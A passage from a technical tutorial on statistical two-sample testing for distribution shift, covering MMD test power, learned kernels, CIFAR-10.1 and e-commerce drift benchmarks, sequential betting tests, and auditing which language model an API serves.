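| Characteristic functions compared at a few optimised frequencies | 17.1% |

If both sets of images came from the same distribution, every rejection rate would be close to 5%, so the results are strong evidence of a shift. A test based on classifier accuracy missed the shift in more than half of the runs, so the earlier non-significant result from a test of this kind is only weak evidence that the datasets have the same distribution.

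The rejection rates are limited as estimates of power because only one CIFAR-10.1 exists, and every repetition used all of it. They measure how often a test rejects when the analyst redraws the CIFAR-10 images and the split. Results would probably vary more if each repetition also used a newly collected CIFAR-10.1.

### The power formula

Suppose both samples have n points. With a shift, the MMD² estimate is approximately normal around the true MMD², with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The test rejects when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold r. Because the estimate's fluctuations without a shift are of order 1/n, r settles to a constant as n grows. The probability of rejecting is therefore

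power ≈ Φ( (MMD² − r/n) / (σ/√n) ) = Φ( √n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If MMD² = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and r = 1, the power is 50% with 100 points per sample, 77% with 400 and 97% with 1,600. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also found that power depended on sample size when it used MMD to detect images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. The power was 91% with batches of 100 images, 78% with 50 and 59% with 20.

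The first term inside Φ grows like √n and the second shrinks like 1/√n, so with a reasonably large sample the first one decides the power. An analyst can't change n but can change the kernel, and the best choice approximately maximises the ratio

J = MMD²/σ.

A kernel with a larger MMD² can give a less powerful test. Suppose that a second kernel doubles MMD² to 0.02 but raises σ to 0.8, with the same r. The ratio of MMD² to σ is then half as large, and with 1,600 points the test's power is 83% instead of 97%. Multiplying a kernel by a constant greater than 1 also increases MMD², but it multiplies σ and r by the same factor, so the test is unchanged. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* therefore compares kernels by their estimated power.

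Liu and colleagues checked the argument by training the same deep kernel with different objectives on four benchmark datasets. Average power was 0.60 when they trained it as a classifier, 0.65 when they maximised MMD², and 0.76 when they maximised J. J omits the second term of the formula, so with small samples the kernel with the highest J may not give the most powerful test.

### The median heuristic and where it fails

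The simplest way to choose a Gaussian kernel's bandwidth is the median heuristic, which makes no reference to test power. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) describes it as setting the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. This matches the kernel to the scale of the data and works when the distributions differ on that scale.

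Liu and colleagues use a two-dimensional example in which a kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance between points barely detects the shift. The source and target both consist of nine clusters in a three-by-three grid, with the same centres. The source clusters are round, while each target cluster is stretched in its own way. If the centres are 10 apart and each cluster has a spread of about 1, the median distance between points is about 14, the distance between diagonal neighbours in the grid. With that bandwidth, two points 3 apart in the same cluster have a similarity of 0.98, almost the same as two identical points, so the kernel is nearly insensitive to the shape of a cluster, which is the only thing that changed. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2020) uses similar data because the main variance in it does not reflect the difference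 between the distributions.

A smaller bandwidth helps, but no single bandwidth is ideal. A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two points, so it has the same width in every cluster and every direction. In this example the best kernel would be narrow in a different direction in each cluster.

### Deep kernels and classifier tests

A deep kernel removes that restriction by passing the data through a neural network φ before comparing them. Liu and colleagues use

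k(x,y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x),φ(y)) + ε] · q(x,y),

where κ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw data, and ε is a small number between 0 and 1. The network can learn to place two points far apart if the difference between them helps to distinguish the datasets. The factor q and the constant ε are a safeguard. Even if training goes wrong and φ maps every image to the same vector, the kernel is still characteristic, so the test can still detect any shift given enough data.

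How much more power a deep kernel gives than a Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth depends on the data. When Liu and colleagues compared 400 real handwritten digits with 400 from a generative network, the power was 0.996 with the deep kernel and 0.363 with the Gaussian kernel. On four-dimensional measurements from particle collisions, with 8,000 points per sample, the power was 0.952 with the deep kernel and 0.923 with the Gaussian kernel.

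A classifier two-sample test can also use a neural network, training it to separate source from target on one part of the data and measuring its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the classifier does no better than chance on average. With 1,031 test images from each dataset, an accuracy of about 51.8% is enough for significance at the 5% level.

This test is a special case of MMD. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, positive when it assigns x to the source. With the kernel that equals 1/4 when both scores are positive and 0 otherwise, the mean embedding of each distribution records only half the probability of a positive score, and so

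MMD = ½ |P(f(s) > 0) − P(f(t) > 0)| = |accuracy − ½|.

Accuracy ignores confidence, so a point that the classifier confidently assigns to the source counts the same as one near the decision boundary. Comparing average scores keeps this information and corresponds to the kernel f(x)f(y). Both versions fix f completely on the training images, whereas a deep kernel fixes only the representation φ and lets the test images determine the witness function. This probably explains part of the gap between 45%, 53% and 74% in the table. The training objective explains another part, because a classifier is trained to minimise classification loss rather than to maximise J.

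### Splitting the data, and avoiding the split

According to *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021), an analyst who tunes a kernel on the samples being tested will reject the null hypothesis "far too often" when there is no shift. Shuffling the sample labels would correct this only if the analyst retrained the kernel's network after every shuffle, which usually takes too much computation, so Liu and colleagues split the data between tuning and testing.

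Splitting the images into training and test sets reduces the test's power, because images used to train the kernel can't be used for testing. But a kernel trained on too few images overfits. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on power for N available points and find that the bound is highest when the training set grows roughly like N^(3/4), so the share of data used for training should shrink as N grows.

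One way to avoid splitting the data is to correct for the kernel selection. Kübler and colleagues combine a fixed list of kernels using the full sample, then adjust the null distribution to account for that choice. Another way is to use many kernels at once, and two tests that do this are common.

MMDAgg runs one MMD test for each kernel in a collection and rejects if any of them does. Running 20 tests at 5% each would produce too many false alarms, so each test needs a stricter level. MMDAgg estimates from the data the most lenient individual level that keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. This level can be more lenient than 5% divided by 20, because tests with similar bandwidths usually agree. According to *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), MMDAgg detects smooth differences optimally up to a very slowly growing factor, even if the analyst doesn't know how smooth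 the difference is.

**MMD-FUSE**, which Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, introduced, combines the kernels into one statistic before testing:

FUSE = (1/λ) · log( average over kernels of exp(λ · MMD²ₖ / Nₖ) ).

Nₖ is the root mean square of kernel k over all pairs of pooled points. *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) explains that normalising by Nₖ makes kernels with different scales comparable. The formula is a soft maximum. If three kernels give normalised values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 and λ is 100, the result is 0.040, which lies between their average of 0.027 and their maximum of 0.05. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) points out that a hard maximum would rise as the analyst added kernels, even irrelevant ones.

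The analyst recomputes the whole statistic for every shuffle, so the threshold accounts for the search over kernels. The bandwidths can come from quantiles of the distances between pooled points, which, like the median, do not depend on which dataset each point came from. The kernels can also include a neural network if the analyst trains it without using that information.

### How dimension affects power

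A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, for 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. Measuring how dimension alone affects a test's power requires choosing what to hold constant as coordinates are added. If every new coordinate differs between the datasets as much as the first, each one adds evidence and the problem gets easier. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* proposes "fair" alternatives, which keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant. For two Gaussians with unit variance in every direction, this divergence is half the squared distance between their means, so a fair comparison keeps that distance fixed. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) uses such a design, shifting each of d coordinates by δ/√d for d between 2 and 2,500.

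On such data, an MMD test with a wide Gaussian kernel is close to a test on the distance between the two sample means. With 100 points per sample and true means 0.5 apart, the power of that test at the 5% level is about 66% in 10 dimensions, 22% in 100 and 9% in 1,000. The shift contributes the same amount to the squared distance in every case, but the sampling noise grows like √d, so the sample size must also grow like √d to keep the same power.

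Less smooth differences take more data to detect. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, measure the difference between two densities by the square root of its integrated square. If that difference has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has, then the smallest difference any test can reliably detect shrinks like n^(−2s/(4s+d)), where n is the sample size and d is the dimension. With s = 2, detecting a difference half as large takes about 6 times as much data in 2 dimensions, 23 times as much in 10, and more than 100 million times as much in 100.

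These are worst cases, and two kinds of low-dimensional structure soften them.

- **The data may vary mainly in a few directions.** Suppose that 10 of 1,000 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 990 have one of 0.1. The noise in the squared distance then depends on the sum of the squared variances, which is 10.1, compared with 10 for the ten wide coordinates alone. If the shift lies in those ten, the power is close to 66% again. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels.
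- **The difference may be confined to a few directions.** If the analyst knew the direction of the shift in the example above and tested only that, the power would be 94% whatever the dimension. A learned kernel can find such directions. Liu and colleagues tried Gaussian mixtures that differ only in the covariance of two coordinates, and as they added more coordinates the deep kernel generally kept the highest power of the six tests.

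With the second kind of structure, the analyst must use up data to find the direction, which gets harder as the number of candidate directions grows.

### Results since 2020

The deep kernel's 74% result is no longer a good guide to what tests can achieve on this problem. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tests on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-10.1, and on real CIFAR-10 images versus images from generative models. The comparisons with generated images use 1,000 images from each source. The table includes two of the paper's four generators: MeanFlow, which produces an image in one step, and ScoreSDE, a diffusion model that takes many steps.

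| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | MeanFlow images | ScoreSDE images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-flow, trained by regression | 99.8% | 35% | 10% |
| Zero-flow, trained for power | 99.5% | 60% | 32% |
| MMD-FUSE | 94% | 79% | 17% |
| MMDAgg | 86% | 75% | 15% |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 83% | 28% | 9% |
| Witness function chosen by automated machine learning | 78% | 16% | 11% |
| Classifier, difference in average score | 43% | 10% | 8% |
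| Classifier, accuracy | 40% | 8% | 7% |

The zero-flow test pairs each source image s with a random target image t. If both come from the same distribution, their midpoint does not indicate which is the source, so the average of t − s given the midpoint is zero. This symmetry extends to other points on the line between them. Wang and colleagues train a small network on half of the data to predict t − s. On the other half, they score how well its predictions align with the real displacements, then randomly flip the signs of the scores to obtain a p-value. The network has 5,763 parameters, compared with more than 700,000 in the deep kernel, so its advantage does not come from size.

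MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg do not learn from separate training data, so they could test on all the images, while the deep kernel tested on about half. This accounts for part of their lead over the deep kernel. The zero-flow tests also gave up half of the data and still came out ahead. The deep kernel scored 83% here and 74% in 2020 under almost the same set-up. The newer figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so small gaps between tests in either table may not be meaningful.

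High rejection rates are evidence of a shift only if the tests rarely reject when there is none. In Wang and colleagues' control runs, where both samples came from the same distribution, the rejection rates were between 3.7% and 6.3%. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) includes a similar control, comparing 8,500 CIFAR-10 test images first with the remaining 1,500 and then with 1,500 images from CIFAR-10.1.

Using more CIFAR-10 images also increases the test's power, which is useful because CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images and CIFAR-10.1 can't be expanded. Wei and colleagues kept 1,000 CIFAR-10.1 images for training and found higher power with several times as many CIFAR-10 images than with equal samples.

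The ranking of the tests changes from column to column. MMD-FUSE beats both zero-flow tests on the MeanFlow images but loses to one of them on the ScoreSDE images. Ribero and colleagues also found that no test was best in all their experiments, although in most settings at least one did well. They used the MMDAgg scheme to combine several kinds of statistic.

ImageNetV2 is a harder case that repeats the replication exercise for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection of photographs. With 2,000 images per dataset, half of them for training, the deep kernel test rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions match in 11% of runs. The classifier tests rejected it in 6%, barely above the false alarm rate, and the zero-flow test trained for power rejected it in 64%. An analyst using only the older tests would probably have concluded that the replication succeeded.

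### Are the two datasets close enough?

Two-sample tests show that CIFAR-10.1 does not follow the CIFAR-10 distribution. But any rebuilt dataset will differ from the original in some way, and a consistent test will detect any fixed difference given enough images. A developer usually wants to know whether the difference is larger than the model can tolerate.

In distribution closeness testing, the analyst picks a distance and a tolerance ε, and the null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most ε. With ε = 0 this is an ordinary two-sample test. With ε above 0, the permutation test no longer works. Shuffling the sample labels produces two samples from the same mixture, so it shows how large the estimated distance gets when the true distance is zero. A test with a threshold set that way would reject the null hypothesis for many pairs that are within the tolerance.

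*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* uses the approximate normal distribution of the estimate instead. With m points per sample, the test rejects at the 5% level when the estimated distance exceeds

ε + 1.645 · σ̂/√m,

where σ̂ estimates the variability of the distance. With ε = 0.10, σ̂ = 0.4 and 400 points per sample, the threshold is 0.133. With 10,000 points it is 0.107. However large the sample, the threshold never falls below the tolerance. Unlike the permutation test's, this guarantee on false alarms holds only approximately, for large samples.

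The distance in this test is a rescaled MMD:

NAMMD = MMD² / (4K − ‖μ_P‖² − ‖μ_Q‖²),

where K is the kernel's largest value, 1 for a Gaussian kernel. The squared length ‖μ_P‖² is the average similarity of two independent points from P, so it is high when the data are concentrated. If MMD² is 0.2, NAMMD is 0.053 for two diffuse distributions with squared lengths of 0.1 and 0.083 for two concentrated ones with squared lengths of 0.8. The reason for the rescaling is that equal MMDs can be unequally easy to detect. In an experiment with 30-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, the paper held MMD² at 0.005 and found smaller p-values for pairs with longer mean embeddings. The gain in power was modest. Across five benchmarks with ε = 0.5, the rescaled test had an average power of 0.951, against 0.924 for plain MMD.

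Choosing ε is the difficult part. The paper suggests setting it to the measured distance between a reference pair of datasets on which the model's performance is known to be acceptable. In one case study, the reference pair was ImageNet and a set of sketches, and the test was used to check whether a set of artistic renderings was further from ImageNet than the sketches were. A standard classifier lost 0.529 in accuracy on the sketches and 0.564 on the renderings. The test used 150 images per sample and no labels, and its conclusions agreed with this ranking. Where no reference pair exists, the analyst can add increasing amounts of noise to the source images and set ε from the largest amount that still seems negligible. For CIFAR-10.1, this would mean testing whether the new photographs are further from CIFAR-10 than slightly noisy copies of CIFAR-10 are.

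The paper recommends reading a non-rejection as "within tolerance", which is safe only when the test has high power. Positive evidence of closeness would require reversing the hypotheses, so that the null hypothesis is that the distance exceeds ε and rejecting it supports closeness. The tolerance also applies to the distance between image distributions, and the same distance can reduce one model's accuracy much more than another's.

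## Altered images and 137 million e-commerce rows

CIFAR-10.1 contains one natural shift, and nobody knows exactly how its photographs differ from the originals. Deliberately altered data are more useful for evaluating the tests, because the experimenter knows what changed and by how much. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) built an early benchmark of this kind in *Failing Loudly*. They considered a deployed model receiving new, unlabelled images, so they tested only for a change in P(X).

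### The image benchmark

The benchmark used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Rabanser and colleagues left the source images alone and altered the target images in ten ways:

- Gaussian noise at three strengths, with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 on pixel values from 0 to 255
- rotation, translation and zoom at three strengths, from rotations of up to 10 degrees to rotations of up to 90
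- adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to make a classifier fail
- removal of images from one class, which changes the mix of classes but not the images themselves
- two combinations of geometric changes with a changed mix of classes

Most of these came in versions that affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

Each image was then represented by its raw pixels or by a shorter vector. The shorter vectors included the first 32 principal components (the directions in which the images vary most), 32 random projections, 32 outputs of a neural network encoder, either trained or left with random weights, and the ten class probabilities from an image classifier trained on the source data.

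Rabanser and colleagues ran two main tests on these vectors. The MMD test used a Gaussian kernel, the median heuristic and a permutation threshold. For the per-feature test, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the K coordinates and rejected if the smallest p-value was below 0.05/K. Dividing the level by the number of tests, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% however the coordinates depend on one another.

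The table gives the percentage of altered datasets that each combination detected at different numbers of target images, averaged over all alterations and both image collections. The MMD results only go up to 1,000 images because the tests require so much computation.

| Representation | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Per-feature | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
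| Principal components | Per-feature | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Principal components | MMD | 15 | 38 | 55 | – |
| Untrained encoder | Per-feature | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Untrained encoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Class probabilities | Per-feature | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| Classifier trained to separate source from target | Accuracy against chance | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

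Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the alteration. With 1,000 images, the per-feature test on class probabilities detected the shift in 87% of the datasets with the strongest noise and 10% of those with the weakest. Using 10,000 images did not raise the 10% rate. The test detected 40% of the datasets with a depleted class. When the target contained only zeros, some of them also transformed, 20 images were enough to detect every case.

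### Why the representation mattered more than the test

With 1,000 images, switching between MMD and the per-feature test changed the detection rate by at most 5 percentage points for every representation except the class probabilities. Switching representations changed it by up to 16 points for the per-feature test and 11 for MMD. In raw pixels, most of the distance between images comes from ordinary variation, such as which digit each one shows, and power falls as dimension grows, for the reasons given for CIFAR-10.1. A classifier discards much of that variation, and its ten outputs change when an alteration affects its predictions.

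Rabanser and colleagues had not expected separate tests with a heavy correction to match MMD. The correction weakens the tests less than it seems to. With 1,000 images in each sample, a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects when the largest gap between the two cumulative curves exceeds about 0.061. Correcting for ten features raises this threshold to 0.077, and correcting for all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image raises it to 0.108. The benchmark also suits per-feature tests, because noise and rotation change the distributions of many individual features. A per-feature test misses a change that affects only the correlation between two features, just as separate tests on X and Y would.

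The class probabilities are an exception, since they were the best representation for the per-feature test and the worst for MMD. MMD probably did badly because the median heuristic set too wide a bandwidth, as it did in the nine-cluster example. A confident classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the probability vectors of two images from different classes are about 1.41 apart. With ten balanced classes, most pairs are of this kind, so the bandwidth is near 1.41. If an alteration lowers a typical top probability from 0.999 to 0.98, the kernel similarity between the two predictions is still above 0.999, and MMD barely changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test depends only on the order of the values, so the same change can produce a large test statistic.

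The benchmark's tests also unexpectedly detected a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, although that split should be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right compared with those in the test set, and comparing the sixes directly gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not hurt the classifier.

None of the MMD tests in the benchmark used a learned kernel or combined several bandwidths, so the results do not show that per-feature tests match the MMD tests available now.

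### An e-commerce table with a constructed outcome

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to check their software before applying it to 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They reran MMD and the per-feature test on raw pixels, and the per-feature test on random projections. The mean absolute error against the published detection rates was between 3.0 and 5.3 percentage points. The largest errors were about 14 points, both for random projections, and they could not fully explain the one at 1,000 images. The reproduction validates their implementation, but because they did not rerun the tests on class probabilities, it does not confirm the benchmark's ranking of representations.

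The Trendyol table feeds a system that recommends collections of products. It had no usable outcome because 148 of its 158 single-number columns, including those for clicks and shopping-cart additions, contained only zeros. Pullu and colleagues therefore constructed an outcome from the other ten columns, using two alternative rules. Under rule A, a row's outcome is 1 if the collection has any visual similarity to the product it started from, as 22% of rows do. Under rule B, the outcome is 1 if there is any text similarity, as there is in 45% of rows. The two rules disagree on 57% of rows.

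Before the drift begins, every outcome follows rule A. Afterwards, a chosen share of rows can switch towards rule B with a set probability. In the strong setting, 60% of rows are eligible and the probability is 0.75, while in the weak setting 10% are eligible and the probability is 0.25. Each setting is combined with sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift, which gives eight scenarios.

The injection changes P(Y|X) but not the values of X, so a test on X alone can't detect it. Pullu and colleagues therefore tested the joint vector of the ten columns and the outcome. They had also tested 20 artificial data streams in which P(X) stays fixed while the labelling rule changes. With the label included, the multivariate tests detected the change in all five families of streams, while the per-feature test missed it in two.

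However, the injected drift also changes P(Y). In the strong setting with a sudden change, the outcome rate rises from 22% to about 32%, so comparing outcome rates would also detect the drift. The Trendyol results show that the joint test can detect a change in the outcome rate, but they don't show that it can detect a change in the relation between X and Y alone.

### The cost of MMD and random Fourier features

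An exact MMD estimate compares every pair of rows, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rows. Each step of the Trendyol scan involved about 2.85 million rows, or about 4 trillion pairs.

Random Fourier features avoid the pairs. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, describe the construction, which starts from the fact that a kernel that depends only on x − y is an average of cosine waves:

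k(x,y) = E cos(ω · (x − y))

For a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, each coordinate of the random frequency ω is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, each wave splits into factors that depend only on x and factors that depend only on y. The analyst draws R frequencies, computes cos(ω · x) and sin(ω · x) for every row and frequency, and averages them within each dataset. The squared distance between the two lists of averages, divided by R, approximates MMD². This takes one pass through the data, and the computation grows in proportion to N × R. Many machines can share the work because their partial sums can be added together. With the 200 features used in the Trendyol scans, each step needs about 570 million feature values, some 7,000 times fewer than the number of pairs.

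In the earlier example, with source points 0, 1, 2, 3 and target points 4, 5, 6, 7, the frequency ω = 0.5 alone gives an MMD² estimate of 2.05, and ω = 1 gives 0.74. The average over all frequencies is 0.911, which is the biased MMD² at σ = 1. At ω = π/2 the estimate is exactly zero, because both datasets then have points at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees around a circle, and each set of points averages to zero.

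This kind of cancellation can defeat the test when the number of frequencies, R, is fixed. Choi and Kim prove that, for any fixed R, the power stays close to the false alarm rate for infinitely many pairs of different distributions, however large the sample. If R grows with the sample size, even very slowly, the test is consistent again. For smooth enough distributions, the test with a suitable R also matches the exact test's best possible detection rate in less than quadratic time.

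Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, compared the exact and approximate methods on artificial 768-dimensional vectors, using 500 vectors per dataset and 500 random features. The two methods' decisions matched under no drift, mild drift and severe drift. Without drift, the approximate value was 0.039 and the exact value was 0.000. Yang attributes this excess to the random projections, but it is about the size expected from the biased MMD estimator. A permutation test accounts for the excess because the value computed after each relabelling includes it too.

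### Results of the Trendyol scan

Pullu and colleagues divided the rows into 50 consecutive buckets of about 2.75 million each and compared every bucket with a fixed reference sample from before the drift, which began in the thirtieth bucket. The table gives averages over all eight scenarios. The sliced Wasserstein test averages the earth mover's distance over random directions.

| Test | Drifted buckets detected | Drift-free buckets flagged | Correlation with drift size | Seconds per bucket |
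|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random Fourier features | 40.2% | 3.2% | 0.427 | 2.7 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 48.2% | 10.0% | 0.422 | 5.5 |
| Exact MMD on subsamples | 100% | 98.4% | −0.022 | 36.2 |
| Per-feature | 100% | 100% | −0.085 | 0.07 |
| Per-feature on random projections | 100% | 100% | 0.109 | 0.6 |

In the four strong scenarios, MMD with random Fourier features detected 80.4% of drifted buckets and flagged 3.2% of drift-free ones. Its statistic correlated at 0.940 with the expected size of the drift in each bucket. Detection was 95% for sudden drift but 71% for gradual and incremental drift, whose first buckets have hardly changed. Each scenario ran once and had at most 21 drifted buckets, so the 71% has a confidence interval from 50% to 86%.

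Pullu and colleagues set the threshold for this test at about the 99th percentile of the statistic in the 29 drift-free buckets of one scenario, rather than by permutation. Even without injected drift, the buckets differed from the reference. With features scaled so that a point's similarity to itself is 1, sampling noise alone would give an average statistic of about 0.00001, but the drift-free buckets averaged about 0.00006, leaving out one outlier. A permutation test with millions of rows would probably have flagged most of these buckets. The calibrated threshold flags buckets that differ from the reference more than ordinary buckets do, which is closer to what a monitoring team needs.

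Bucket 25 was the outlier, with a statistic about 20 times the drift-free average. It probably accounts for the entire false alarm rate, since one bucket in 29 is 3.4%. Its collections were 19% larger than those in the reference, and their similarity scores were 11–13% lower. The test had therefore detected a real shift that the experimenters had not introduced.

The per-feature test rejected in every bucket because of columns that contain identifiers. One has about 5.9 million distinct values and another about 183,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats identifiers as quantities, and the gap between the cumulative curves for these columns was about 0.20 with or without drift. The gap for the outcome column was about 0.06, and the threshold for 10,000 reference rows, 20,000 bucket rows and 11 columns is about 0.02. The test used the first rows of the reference table and of each bucket instead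 of random samples, so the identifiers could differ systematically between the reference and the bucket. Pullu and colleagues did not rerun the test with matched samples or without the identifiers, so they can't say whether the sampling or the identifiers caused the failure.

The test on random projections and the exact MMD test, which also used the first rows, also flagged nearly every bucket. For exact MMD, Pullu and colleagues suspect that this happened because the bandwidth varied between buckets. Unrepresentative rows are at least as plausible a cause, because a valid permutation test should reject when the two samples really differ.

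No test worked under weak drift. MMD with random Fourier features detected none of the drifted buckets, and the sliced Wasserstein test detected 10–17% of them while flagging 8–10% of the drift-free ones. The other three tests still rejected every bucket. Weak drift raises the outcome rate only from about 21.9% to 22.5%. With 100,000 reference rows, that is about four standard errors, which is detectable in principle. But even the normal-looking buckets next to number 25 matched the reference only to within 2% on each feature, which allows the outcome rate to differ by up to 0.4 points. The weak drift was about as large as the table's ordinary variation, so more rows would not separate the two.

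### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

If the 50 tests in a scan, one for each bucket, were independent and run at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 92%. They are not independent, because every bucket is compared with the same reference sample, so an unusual reference affects all of them at once. Pullu and colleagues therefore report a scan's rates as descriptions of what happened and do not claim a 5% level for the whole scan.

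The problem remains if the analyst pools the data instead of splitting them into buckets. Suppose a hospital tests all its records to date at the end of each week and raises an alarm the first time the p-value is at or below 0.05. For an ordinary test of a mean, the false alarm rate is 14% after five equally spaced looks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. It approaches 100% if the testing never stops, because random fluctuations eventually push the p-value below any fixed threshold. A Bonferroni correction for the number of looks would solve this, but the analyst must fix that number in advance, and a monitoring system has no planned end.

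### Testing by betting

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, replace the p-value with the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the two distributions differ. The gambler starts with 1 unit, and the data arrive in pairs, one source point sᵢ and one target point tᵢ. Before seeing a pair, the gambler chooses a function gᵢ with values between −½ and ½ and a stake λᵢ, using only earlier pairs. The wealth W then changes according to

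Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ · [1 + λᵢ (gᵢ(sᵢ) − gᵢ(tᵢ))]

If there is no shift, gᵢ has the same average on both sides, so the factor in brackets averages exactly 1 whatever the gambler chose, and the game is fair. The test rejects if the wealth ever reaches 20. Ville's inequality limits the probability of this in a fair game to 1/20, or 5%, however long the game runs. If the probability were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would have an expected wealth above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game that starts with 1. The analyst can therefore check the wealth after every pair and stop at any time, and doesn't need permutations.

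In the invented hospital example with a covariate shift, 30% of source patients and 60% of target patients are frequent emergency visitors. Suppose g is −½ for frequent visitors and ½ for the others, and the stake is 0.5. The wealth grows by half when the target patient is a frequent visitor and the source patient is not, which happens in 42% of pairs. It halves in the opposite case, which happens in 12% of pairs, and otherwise stays the same. The wealth then typically reaches 20 after about 34 pairs. If 30% of patients at both hospitals were frequent visitors, gains and losses would be equally likely, and the wealth would typically shrink by about 6% per pair.

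The gambler does not know the best function in advance, so the MMD version of the test estimates the witness function from earlier pairs and adjusts the stake as results come in. Shekhar and Ramdas prove that the false alarm guarantee holds for any such strategy, and that with good strategies the test eventually detects any shift. Larger shifts take fewer pairs to detect. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) defines consistency for sequential tests as this certainty of eventually rejecting when the distributions differ.

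An analyst may run out of data before the wealth reaches 20. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) uses a randomised final decision in this case. The analyst draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects if the wealth is at least 20U, so a final wealth of 12 leads to rejection with probability 0.6. This increases the test's power and keeps its 5% limit on false positives. Betting can also be used for sequential tests of P(Y|X), which need further assumptions.

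A long period without a shift can delay the detection of a later one. With the fixed bets of the hospital example, 100 pairs without a shift typically reduce the gambler's wealth to about 0.002. If a shift then begins, the gambler needs about 104 pairs instead of 34 to reach 20. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that starts a new gambler with 1 unit at every observation and adds up the wealth of all of them. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold such as 1,000. Because the total grows even without a shift, the guarantee is now about the average time to the first false alarm. In the ideal version, a threshold of 1,000 makes that average at least 1,000 observations.

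Their method also removes the need for pairs by comparing each new observation with the average over a fixed calibration set from before any change. The guarantee then holds only approximately, for large calibration sets, but 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments. One experiment used an AI system's draft clinical notes and clinicians' edits to them at the University of California, San Francisco, from before and after a known model update. Monitors that kept learning which direction to bet on detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a direction fixed in advance.

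## Which language model is an API serving?

Many companies sell access to language models through an API, which takes a prompt and returns a completion without revealing which model wrote it. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Meta's Llama, so several companies may host nominally the same model. A host can cut its costs by quantising the weights (storing each number in fewer bits). It can also fine-tune the model, change how it samples words, or add a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that makes the text recognisable later. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking a host as a two-sample problem. The source is a set of completions from the published weights, and the target is a set from the host's endpoint, its API address for that model.

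An auditor of an API writes the prompts, X, and can send the same ones to both models, so a rejection by a test on the pair (X,Y) is evidence that the responses, Y, differ. A hospital can't choose its patients, so there the same test may reject because of a change in X, Y or both.

### Fixing the prompts

Let x be a prompt and y a completion. The auditor chooses a distribution π over m prompts and collects N prompt–completion pairs from each side. If P(y|x) describes the reference model and Q(y|x) the endpoint, the null hypothesis is

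π(x) P(y|x) = π(x) Q(y|x) for every x and y.

Both joint distributions use the same prompt distribution π, so they are equal exactly when the two models have the same distribution of completions for every prompt in the set. Covariate shift is impossible, so a joint test is also a test of P(Y|X).

The kernel that Gao and colleagues use compares completions only when they answer the same prompt:

k((x,y), (x′,y′)) = 1{x = x′} · k̃(y,y′)

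The indicator 1{x = x′} equals 1 when the prompts are identical and 0 otherwise, and k̃ is any kernel on completions. Two independent pairs from the reference both contain prompt x with probability π(x)², so the average similarity within the reference is Σₓ π(x)² E k̃(y,y′), where y and y′ are two completions of x. The other two terms of MMD² split up in the same way, and therefore

MMD² = Σₓ π(x)² MMD²(x),

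where MMD²(x) compares the two models' completions of prompt x under k̃. With m equally likely prompts, this is the average of MMD²(x) divided by m. Gao and colleagues write it as the plain average. The constant factor has no effect on the test.

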